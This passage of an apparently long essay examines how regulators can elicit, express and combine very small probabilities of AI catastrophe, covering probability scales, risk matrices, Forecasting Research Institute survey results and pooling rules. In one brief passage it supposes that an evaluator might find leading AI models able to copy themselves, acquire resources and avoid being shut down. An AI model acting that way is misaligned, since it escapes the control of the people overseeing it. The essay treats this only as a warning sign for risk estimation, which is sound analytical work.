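| UK National Risk Register | below 0.2% |

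None of these scales can express the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about extinction from AI by 2030. Their XPT medians, 0.0001% and 0.02% respectively, both fall into the lowest category on three of the scales and below the 2015 US scale, which starts at 1%. Their medians for extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are easier to separate. On the IPCC scale, the first is "exceptionally unlikely" and the second is "very unlikely".

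The same phrase can mean different probabilities on different scales. "Very unlikely" means 0 to 10% on the IPCC's scale but 15% to 28% on the National Intelligence Council's. A regulator who reads that experts consider a catastrophe very unlikely therefore has to know which scale they used. Even then, she learns only that the probability lies somewhere in a range that may be far above her limit.

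Whole percentages have the same trouble near zero, even though they look much finer. A forecaster who has to choose a whole number will report 0.6% as 1%, but will report both 0.4% and one in a billion as 0. About 90 of her 101 possible answers are for probabilities above 10%.

### Powers of ten

An alternative is to make each category's upper bound ten times that of the category below. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which applies methods from industries such as nuclear power to AI, uses such a scale. Its likelihood level 8 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 up to certainty, level 7 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to level 4, which covers 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Four of these five levels divide up probabilities below 10%, whereas eleven equal bins would put everything below about 9% in a single bin.

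This scale also gives everyday examples to help assessors choose a level, but some are in the wrong place. A straight flush on the first five cards in poker has a probability of about 1 in 65,000, but the table puts it between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Four of a kind, at about 1 in 4,200, belongs in that level but is placed one level lower. Rolling a double six three times in a row has a probability of 1 in 46,656, and the table puts it two levels too high, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Specialists misplaced these events by one or two levels even though their probabilities can be calculated exactly, so assessors should be careful about placing an AI catastrophe on the same scale by intuition.

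The accuracy lost by using categories a factor of ten wide depends on how good the estimates are. Suppose an assessor replaces each estimate with the middle of its category on a log scale, which changes it by a factor of at most 3.2. If her error factor was 10, rounding increases it only to about 13. If it was 2, rounding increases it to about 3.6. These figures assume that her own errors are log-normal and independent of where the estimate falls in its category. Powers of ten are therefore good enough for rough judgements, but they lose much of the precision of a good model. An assessor with a better method can split each category in two at its middle, or just report the number.

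The true probability may also lie outside the reported category. An assessor with an error factor of 10 has a 90% range too wide to fit in any single category. She could report a best guess of level 5 with a range from level 4 to level 6, which gives a regulator much more information than "level 5" alone.

The boundaries should match the limits a regulator intends to apply. A limit of 1 in 10,000 matches the boundary between levels 4 and 5. But if the limit is 0.03%, even an assessor who is certain that a risk belongs in level 5 cannot tell whether it passes, because that level runs from 0.01% to 0.1%. The scale should also let an assessor who thinks a risk is smaller than the lowest category answer "below 1 in 10 million", for example, without having to claim that it is zero.

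### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine a scale of likelihood with a scale of severity in a grid called a risk matrix. Each cell has a rating, often a colour, with green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. A risk assessor finds the row and column that fit a hazard and reads off the rating without having to multiply anything, which is much of the method's appeal.

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The reason is easiest to see in a two-by-two matrix. Suppose probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. The cell with high probability and high loss is red, the one with low probability and low loss is green, and the other two are yellow. A hazard in the red cell has an expected loss (probability times loss) of at least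 0.25, and one in the green cell has at most 0.25, so their order is certain.

The ratings are certain to put two hazards in the right order only when one is red and the other is green. A yellow hazard with a probability of 0.9 and a loss of 0.45 has an expected loss of about 0.4, which is higher than the 0.36 of a red hazard with a probability and loss of 0.6. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, only 1 in 8 random pairs will have one red and one green hazard. In the rest, the ratings are either equal or might be in the wrong order.

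Risk matrices sometimes rank hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example that Cox took from a US military safety standard. One hazard spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second, but the matrix ranks the second as the greater risk. Such reversals are most likely when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Harms from AI usually follow this pattern, and a regulator may need to compare frequent fraud with a remote chance of mass death.

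Cox also proved a theorem about when the colours can agree with the underlying numbers, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. One of his requirements is that every hazard in a red cell should be a greater risk than every hazard in a green cell. Suppose the lowest category of likelihood is "below 1%". Some hazards in that category's cell for human extinction would have a probability so close to zero that their expected loss is smaller than that of some hazards in a green cell, so the extinction cell cannot be red. A 0.9% chance of extinction would then have to get the same yellow or green rating as a chance of one in a trillion, although almost any regulator would want to treat them differently.

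A matrix built on powers of ten avoids some of these faults. Its lowest category can have a floor, such as 1 in 100,000, with a separate category for anything below. If severity also rises tenfold with each level, assessors can rank hazards by adding the two levels, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Each cell then covers a factor of 100 in expected loss, so two hazards are certain to be in the right order if their totals differ by at least two. In a five-by-five grid with hazards spread evenly over the cells, 61% of pairs differ by that much. This is a large improvement on Cox's figure, though the comparison is loose because he assumed different grids and only a few colours. An assessor who already has numbers for both probability and severity can multiply them and do without the matrix.

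### "Low" and "very low" in system cards

AI developers also rate risks in words. Anthropic's system cards of July and September 2026 (the safety reports it publishes with its models) use the ratings "very low" and "low". A regulator can compare such a rating with a numerical limit only if the developer states which probabilities it covers. Otherwise, one reader may take "very low" to mean 2% and another 1 in a million. If these were monthly risks, 2% would exceed the AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 1% a month, while 1 in a million would be far below it.

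A rating of risk is also more ambiguous than a rating of likelihood. "Low risk" could mean that a catastrophe is improbable, that the expected harm is small, or that the model adds little to the danger from models already on the market. If a developer rates one model "very low" and a later one "low", readers cannot tell whether it thinks the risk has doubled or increased a thousandfold.

Defining verbal ratings with numbers makes them precise enough only if the numbers are small enough for the limit in question. Suppose a developer defines "very low" as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths within twelve months of release. That would be much clearer than the words alone, but a model with this rating could still be above or below a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the same harm and period. The developer would have to add a lower category or publish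 the estimate itself. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions rather than replacing them, so a developer could keep "very low" for readers who find it helpful and put the range beside it.

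## Asking people for very small probabilities

The wording of a question can change people's estimates of a very small probability much more than the choice of scale does. In a follow-up to the XPT, members of the public cut their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of more than 500,000 when FRI asked the question differently. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament answered only the original kind of question, so nobody knows how much their estimates would have changed.

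### The tournament

The XPT's 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made their forecasts between June and October 2022. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes the recruitment in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. FRI wrote to people in universities, industry and think tanks who had worked on AI, climate change, biological threats or nuclear war. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Karger calls the group a convenience sample because it consists of people willing to spend four months forecasting. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom regard human extinction as an urgent problem.

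The participants first made their forecasts in private. They then discussed them in teams from their own group, then in teams that mixed superforecasters with experts, and finally read another team's reasoning. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Karger thinks this matters for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not much for the final estimates.

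FRI set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A bonus payable in 2100 would give participants little incentive, so for the long-run questions FRI also asked them to predict what superforecasters and experts would answer, and rewarded them for coming close. Karger and colleagues had proposed this kind of reward for questions about existential risk. Karger reports an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in which this kind of reward worked about as well as paying for accuracy, and better than paying nothing.

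That experiment used questions that the researchers could soon settle. Rewarding people for predicting other people's answers cannot correct an error that everyone shares. If superforecasters generally overestimate tiny risks, the participant who predicts their answers best will also give too high a number. FRI mainly reports participants' own beliefs, for which it offered no reward.

The AI experts disagreed widely about the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Their median was 3%, but a quarter of them answered 0.25% or less and a quarter answered 12% or more, so even the middle half of their answers spanned a factor of 48. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them answered 1% or less.

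Debate barely moved either group, even though FRI gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates found their comments most useful. The median private forecasts at the start were 6% for the AI experts and 0.5% for the superforecasters. From there, the gap between them halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but the ratio only fell from 12 to 8. Karger puts little weight on even this change, because the participants were influencing one another and other news about AI was arriving at the time. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

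More discussion did not help much either. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, but their views hardly converged. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, which was 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. But when FRI asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group answered 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was apparently about when a disaster might happen. A regulator who asked both groups only about 2100 could easily conclude that they disagreed about whether AI is dangerous at all.

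### The same people, asked twice

FRI also asked 912 college graduates the extinction questions. Their median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median for extinction from AI was 2%, also between the other two groups' medians. Karger's first thought was that FRI might as well have asked random people on the internet.

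FRI then surveyed the same sample again using a different form. It began with ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then had to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | Reduction |
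|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

If a regulator had set a limit of 0.1% for extinction from AI by 2100, the public's first median estimate would have been 20 times the limit and the second would have been 30,000 times below it. The risk had not changed between the two answers, so at least one median must be wrong by a factor of several hundred or more, but the survey cannot show which.

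The cause of the fall in estimates is also unclear, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Commenters on FRI's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that a list containing several very rare events would lower answers whatever the format. Another suspected the odds format, since people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some people the rare events as percentages and others the odds format with only common events as examples. It should use new respondents, because people who have already answered 5% may take a list of rare events as a hint that their first answer was too high.

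When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger thinks these people may be badly calibrated, or they may be using the lowest number available to mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers depend on where the list ends, and a regulator should not read them as estimates.

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the odds format would change the estimates of experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts had already formed views on these questions and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a commenter pointed out that even a much smaller effect would be enormous. If the format lowered the superforecasters' median by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, both groups would put extinction from AI at roughly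 1 in 300,000. Karger said that, as of September 2024, FRI had not yet tried the format on either group.

The experts' settled views may not protect them as much as the employee hoped. People who work on AI risk have spent years reading one another's estimates, nearly all in percentages. Their answers could be stable because they have thought hard about the risk, or because they started from the same few published numbers. Karger recalls XPT arguments in which an expert cited figures from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

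### Why answers drift away from zero

People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking the question changes the belief the researcher wants to measure. The post cites prospect theory, a 1979 account by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose between gambles. That theory concerns how people act on probabilities they have been told, not how they estimate unknown ones. However, in experiments where they must judge the chances themselves, people's estimates follow a similar pattern, too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones.

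The classic evidence comes from estimates of causes of death, which can be checked against official statistics. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People overestimated deaths from rare causes, such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from common ones, such as diabetes and stroke. Their answers also depended on the example they were given. People told that motor accidents killed about 50,000 people a year generally gave higher estimates for the other causes than people told that electrocution killed about 1,000.

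Part of the upward drift arises because probabilities can't go below zero. A forecaster who believes a risk is 0.01% can overstate it by 5 percentage points but understate it by at most 0.01 points, so careless answers raise the average. Stan Pinsent, in a comment on Morris's post, argues that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% than the reverse, because they hardly ever think about anything that rare. He adds, correctly, that a few people who err in the opposite direction have little effect on a median. But a median doesn't protect against an upward error that most of the panel makes. If 60 of 100 forecasters believe 0.01% and write 1%, the median is 1%.

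Whole percentages encourage this error, because for many people 1% is the smallest number above zero. Some people's smallest nonzero answer is much higher. Karger recounts an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist, and when asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%. Someone who considers 15% optimistic is presumably using the number to convey an attitude.

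Splitting an event into cases can also raise the estimate. For a 1994 paper on support theory, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the death of a randomly chosen American, and the students gave natural causes an average probability of 58%. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. Naming a case brings it to mind, and people then give it more weight than it had in their estimate of the total.

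With very small probabilities, this effect combines with rounding. If a forecaster never writes anything between 0 and 1%, and a questionnaire lists ten ways AI could cause extinction, she can easily reach a total of 10% without believing any of them is likely.

The XPT's superforecasters do not seem to have made this mistake. Their median probabilities of extinction by 2100 from AI, from nuclear war and from engineered pathogens add up to 0.46%, which is less than their median of 1% for all causes together. Their forecasts for 2030 follow the same pattern.

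Splitting an event into successive steps usually has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks extinction would require five steps, and gives each a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then about 3%. If she gives each step 20%, it is about 0.03%. Vasco Grilo, also commenting on Morris's post, expects that estimates of extinction risk would fall a lot if FRI split up its questions this way. He may be right, but the lower estimates would not necessarily be more accurate. An analyst can push an estimate up by listing many routes to disaster, or down by listing many obstacles along a single route.

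### Odds and comparison events

Frequencies such as "1 in 2,000" may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present numbers to the public. The review also reports that people generally find a risk less worrying as a percentage than as a frequency, so "5%" sounds safer than "1 in 20". This could help explain the direction of FRI's result. If odds make a risk sound larger, a respondent who wants to convey that extinction is unlikely has to choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. However, this effect alone seems unlikely to produce a factor of 600,000.

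The review recommends presenting a risk in more than one format. Researchers can also use more than one format when they ask forecasters to estimate a risk. If a forecaster types 0.5%, the form can display this as 1 in 200 and let her confirm or change her answer. This catches misplaced decimal points, and it may reveal that she has no stable opinion.

Frequencies only help if people can picture the group concerned. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes work with medical specialists on cancer of the oesophagus, which is uncommon in the Netherlands. The specialists found it very difficult or impossible to imagine 100 patients with a particular combination of characteristics. Asking them to choose between lotteries, another standard way to elicit probabilities, also failed because many of the lotteries described rare or unethical situations. Forecasters asked to picture a million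 runs of the 21st century, of which three end in extinction, have even less experience to go on.

Comparison events are meant to supply that experience. Karger demonstrated them on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking her how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. He offered her a choice between 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and she guessed below 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4.

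Here the comparison raised the estimate, so comparison events do not always push answers down. It helped because lightning and stings have similar probabilities and Rodriguez knew something about both, but nobody knows whether lightning is a suitable comparison for extinction from AI. If the true probability is 3%, a list full of events rarer than 1 in 100,000 will draw forecasters away from it. Karger is hopeful about comparison events but says he does not know whether they improve accuracy on average or just anchor people to the wrong numbers.

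A researcher can reduce the bias by spreading the comparison events evenly over the whole range. *The Improbability Scale* provides a ready-made set, in which an event's score is the base-10 logarithm of its probability, without the minus sign. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, having a birthday tomorrow 2.6, being struck by lightning in a given year 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. The descriptions have to be exact, because a forecaster who confuses being struck by lightning in a given year with dying from lightning in a lifetime loses the benefit of the comparison.

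Anchors can also make forecasters look more certain. In an experiment with 732 people, van Veldhuizen and Wengström (2024) found that an anchor shifted the whole distribution of a person's beliefs as well as the average. People who saw an anchor before answering reported narrower distributions than people who saw none. A panel that has studied a list of comparison events may therefore claim a smaller error factor than is justified. Asking forecasters for a full distribution instead of a single average may be a partial remedy, since it reduced the effect of anchors in the same experiment. For example, a forecaster could give the probability that the true risk lies below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and so on.

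### Narrower steps and a magnified scale

Pinsent suggests asking for the order of magnitude first. A forecaster decides whether the probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, or lower, and then narrows it within that range. She does not need to know how often lightning kills people to do this. It also stops her from settling on 1% merely because it is the lowest familiar number.

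However, the set of ranges can act as an anchor too. When FRI shortened its list of examples, several respondents moved to the new lowest value, and people might do the same with ranges. The order of the questions may also matter. Someone who starts at 1 in 10 and keeps answering "lower" may stop at a higher probability than someone who starts at 1 in a billion and keeps answering "higher", because each has to decide how many steps are enough. A researcher can easily check this by starting half the panel from each end. If the two halves finish two orders of magnitude apart, the procedure has not shown that people hold beliefs precise to within a factor of ten.

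Woloshin and colleagues (2000) designed a similar aid on paper, a magnified scale for medical risks. It shows 0 to 100% along a line, with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part below 1%, where the scale continues in powers of ten. The specialists in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* had trouble with a plain line. It was marked only at 0, 0.5 and 1, and they felt that it gave them very little to go on. They also had to put several related probabilities on the same line, and seemed to space their marks to look attractive.

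A magnified scale lets a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.01% say so, but she can also infer from it that the researcher expects some answers in that range. This is harmless when a patient is estimating a risk that doctors already know is small, but it isn't neutral for AI catastrophe, because experts and superforecasters disagree about whether the probability is below 1%.

### Checking answers against each other

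Pinsent also proposes showing forecasters what their answers imply. For example, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance of extinction from biological causes and a 0.8% chance of extinction from natural pandemics would see that she attributes 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and could change either number. Similar messages could appear when a forecaster's estimate of yearly risk does not fit her total for the century.

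Even professionals need such checks. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked forecasters at a conference about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their answers averaged 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would follow, and their answers averaged 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the story more vivid and more than tripled the average estimate, even though a suspension that follows an invasion cannot be more probable than a suspension for any reason.

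*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) discusses whether it is easier to ask people only which of two events is more likely. Such comparisons may be more stable than numerical estimates, because a small change in someone's opinion rarely reverses them. But people's comparisons also routinely break basic rules of probability, and checking them thoroughly quickly becomes laborious, because even a few basic events produce a very large number of pairs.

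The main weakness of consistency checks is that they cannot detect when all the estimates are too high or too low by a similar factor. If a forecaster divides all her small probabilities by 1,000, nearly every relationship between them stays the same. In the public's answers to FRI, a 2% chance of extinction from AI is consistent with a 5% chance of extinction from any cause, but so is a 1 in 30 million chance of the first with a 1 in 15 million chance of the second.

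### Asking for a ratio

The public's median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times its median for extinction from AI when people answered in percentages, and twice that median when they answered in odds. It is encouraging that the ratio hardly changed, even though both medians were nearly six orders of magnitude lower with odds. This suggests that people can have a fairly steady opinion about how two risks compare while having almost no opinion about the absolute size of either. The evidence is limited, however, because it compares only group medians, and some respondents may have written nearly the same tiny number for both questions.

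Lichtenstein and her colleagues tested relative judgements directly by naming two causes of death and asking which killed more people. Their subjects could generally identify the more common cause only when it was more than twice as common as the other. They did much worse with some pairs, especially when the rarer cause got more attention in the news. Being able to distinguish risks that differ by a factor of two would be good enough for many of the limits discussed earlier. But the subjects had heard about these causes of death all their lives, and nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophe.

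FRI's study of biological risk, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), is a good example of questions that yield a ratio. (LLMs are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.) The study asked experts for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and their median estimate was 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when they assumed that an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed a set of safeguards, including screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

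On these medians, the capability multiplies the risk by five and the safeguards remove most of the increase. The ratio of five is still right if the experts overestimate all such risks by the same factor, but not if they add roughly the same amount to every small probability. If each answer were 0.27 percentage points too high, for example, the true figures would be 0.03% and 1.23%, and the capability would multiply the risk by 41. Overestimating small probabilities in this way can therefore make a dangerous capability look much less important than it is.

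The method also works for people who think the total risk is small. In FRI's smaller project on AI, the sceptics said their estimate of the risk by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics and the concerned group could agree that this finding would be alarming without agreeing on the initial probability.

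Analysts cannot tell from a ratio alone whether a system exceeds a limit on added risk. In the biological study, multiplying the baseline by five adds 1.2 percentage points a year if the baseline is 0.3%, but only 0.012 points if it is 0.003%. Ratios are most useful when analysts can estimate the baseline separately, for instance from past outbreaks or attacks. A regulator could then ask experts only how much the new system changes the risk.

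### FRI's tests of tiny probabilities

In 2023, FRI announced experiments that, according to Morris, would test whether top forecasters with good incentives avoid contradicting themselves about very improbable events, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds. Researchers can run a simulated world many millions of times on a computer to learn how likely an event is there, say 1 in 100,000, and then compare the forecasters' answers with that figure. FRI was also trying a technique from the study of perception, in which people only say whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

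A year later, Karger described a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. FRI had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people by then, and Karger did not know whether the finding would hold up. As of October 2026, FRI does not appear to have published the results of these tests.

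A way of asking that works for lightning deaths may not work for AI risk. Karger suggests moving from one to the other in stages, with questions such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now. Past data help somewhat with that question, but forecasters also have to think about how technology will change. If a way of asking improves accuracy on past death rates and on questions like this one, that would be a reason to use it for catastrophes, though nobody could confirm that it works there.

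Karger recommends that anyone who uses these estimates in a model add some uncertainty to allow for the way FRI asked the questions. A regulator can measure how much to add by splitting her panel at random and asking one half for percentages and the other for odds. Suppose the medians are 0.4% and 0.01%. They differ by a factor of 40, so if either could be right, an estimate midway between them on a log scale needs an error factor of at least 6.3, the square root of 40. For the public's two answers about extinction from AI, the same calculation gives an error factor of about 775.

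## Combining estimates that differ a hundredfold

Once a panel has given its estimates, a regulator has to combine them into one number to compare with her limit. Her method hardly matters if the estimates are close together, but it can determine whether the system passes if they differ by orders of magnitude.

Suppose five experts put the yearly risk of an AI system causing some catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the limit is 1%. The system passes if we use the median estimate, 0.1%, but fails if we use the arithmetic mean, 2.2%. The two rules disagree for any limit between those two values and agree for limits outside that range.

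### The pooling rules

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together, which here is 0.1%. This is equivalent to averaging the answers on a log scale. However, the geometric mean can give an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If one expert says 1% and another says 99%, it is about 10% for the event happening and also about 10% for the event not happening.

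The geometric mean of odds fixes this. The regulator converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result o back to a probability, o/(1 + o). For 1% and 99%, this gives 50%. For small probabilities, this method gives almost the same result as the geometric mean of the probabilities.

The next table shows how each rule responds when one of the five experts gives a more extreme answer.

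| Rule | Original answers | Highest raised from 10% to 50% | Lowest cut to 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.004% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.004% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% | 10.2% | 2.2% |

Under the arithmetic mean, any one of five experts can stop a system by answering 5% or more, because that answer alone brings the mean to the 1% limit. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 1% a month uses a weighted average of assessors' estimates, so it would give its assessors this power. Under the geometric mean of odds, one expert can clear a system by giving a very low answer. If four experts say 10% and the fifth says 1 in 2 million, the pooled estimate is just under 1%. The median is the hardest to manipulate, since it takes three of the five experts to move it across the limit. But it ignores how far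 away the other answers are, even if an expert who says 10% has found something the others missed.

A single estimate of zero makes both geometric means zero. Analysts usually drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and in the second case the result depends on the number they choose. If the lowest of the five experts had said zero, replacing that zero with 1 in a million would give a geometric mean of 0.06%, while 1 in a quadrillion would give 0.001%.

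### The record on settled questions

The geometric mean of odds has been more accurate than the median or the arithmetic mean on two large sets of questions with known answers. Satopää and colleagues (2014) found this when they pooled the answers of 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The other set was 847 resolved Metaculus questions. With extra weight on recent forecasts, the average log score penalty there was 0.370 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean. Without the extra weight, all three methods had penalties higher than any of these, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of method.

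The Metaculus comparison is a good reason to use the geometric mean of odds for elections and wars, but it provides little evidence about catastrophes because it covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%. A 1978 experiment by Seaver found little difference between the rules for combining estimates, but it used trivia questions where the answers lay between 5% and 95%. Neither study could show which rule is best when one expert says 0.001% and another says 10%.

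Satopää and colleagues got even better scores by extremizing, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. This is meant to correct for forecasters being too cautious because each has only part of the evidence. The best power depends on the forecasters. On Metaculus, a power of 2.5 gave a worse log score than no correction, while 1.5 gave a better one on recent questions. A power of 1.5 would lower the five experts' pooled estimate of 0.1% to about 0.003%, and a power of 2.5 would lower it to about 1 in 30 million. A regulator shouldn't let a correction tuned on ordinary questions lower a catastrophe estimate this much.

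### The case for averaging probabilities

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the arithmetic mean of probabilities over the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. Its first argument is that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when they should. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the arithmetic mean gives each event a third.

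The discrepancy is small in that example, but it can be large for small risks. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 0.1% chance that a pandemic does, and another expert swaps the two numbers. Both put the total at 10.1%. But the geometric mean of odds for each cause is about 1%, so a regulator who pools the estimates for each cause separately and adds the results gets 2.1%. If her limit were 5%, whether the total exceeded it would depend on whether she split the question. She could rescale the pooled numbers to restore the total, but then, as the essay's author points out in the comments, her estimate for AI would depend on which other questions she asked.

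If the experts agree on how strongly a new piece of evidence counts, a regulator who uses the geometric mean of odds gets the same final estimate whether they revise their estimates before she pools them or she pools first and revises the result. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Its defenders reply that new evidence should also change how much she trusts each expert, so she shouldn't keep their weights equal.

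The essay's argument about decisions seems the most relevant to thresholds. If the regulator thinks one of the five experts is roughly right but has no idea which, then under the rules of probability her estimate should be the arithmetic mean of theirs. For a catastrophe that would kill 1,000 people, the mean gives 22 expected deaths a year, while the median gives one. A regulator who sets a limit by comparing benefits with expected losses therefore needs the arithmetic mean.

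A commenter on the essay objects that this rule can give foolish results. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like a very good investment. Another commenter replies with a case in which the estimates are the same but the tenth should be taken seriously. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine calculate from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

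An extreme probability can reflect strong evidence or simply be where an expert starts, and no rule that uses only the numbers can handle both cases. People often favour the geometric mean because they assume an expert would not give an extreme probability without strong evidence, which is sometimes true. In one commenter's simulation, experts looked at the same developing situation at different times. The later ones tended to be both better informed and more extreme, and the geometric mean of odds did better. But someone who knows nothing special about a coin also starts with an extreme probability, giving any particular sequence of 20 flips a chance of about 1 in a million. Someone who gives one sequence 10% is claiming to know a lot. For a catastrophe that has never happened, an estimate of 10% may likewise need more justification than a much lower one.

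The right combined estimate is sometimes higher or lower than every expert's estimate. Suppose everyone starts at 0.1%, and two experts each find separate evidence that raises their estimate to 1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate about 9%. The regulator can only learn this by asking the experts for their reasons.

### Uncertainty about the probability itself

Wide uncertainty also raises a single expert's mean estimate above her median. If she thinks a risk is probably about 0.001% but could be a hundred times higher or lower, the high values raise the mean much more than the low ones reduce it.

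If her uncertainty is log-normal, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the probability. Her 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side, so σ is the logarithm of the error factor divided by 1.645. With an error factor of 100:

- σ = ln(100)/1.645 = 4.605/1.645 = 2.80
- σ²/2 = 3.92
- exp(3.92) ≈ 50
- mean ≈ 50 × 0.001% = 0.05%

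If the limit is 0.01%, her median estimate is a tenth of the limit and her mean is five times the limit. She is nearly 80% confident that the risk is below the limit, but the expected harm is still too high.

This mean depends on the upper tail, the part of her distribution that she knows least about. Nearly half of it comes from a chance of about 1 in 400 that the risk is above 2.5%, and few people can say whether such a chance is 1 in 400 or 1 in 4,000. The formula also allows probabilities above 100%. This makes little difference with an error factor of 100, but with an error factor of 1,000 the formula gives a mean of 6.8%, compared with 0.8% when values are capped at 100%. A regulator who uses means should therefore ask directly about the upper tail instead of deriving it from a range and an assumed curve.

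### Bates on the spread of AI risk

Alex Bates, a health economist, argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that the spread of estimates matters at least as much as their centre. The essay was one of six winners of Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. It treats catastrophe from an out-of-control AI as a chain of six steps that must all happen. For example, safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and an AI that seeks power must succeed in disempowering humanity.

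Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%. He then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, he picked a random respondent's answer for each of six steps and multiplied the answers together. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no aliens.

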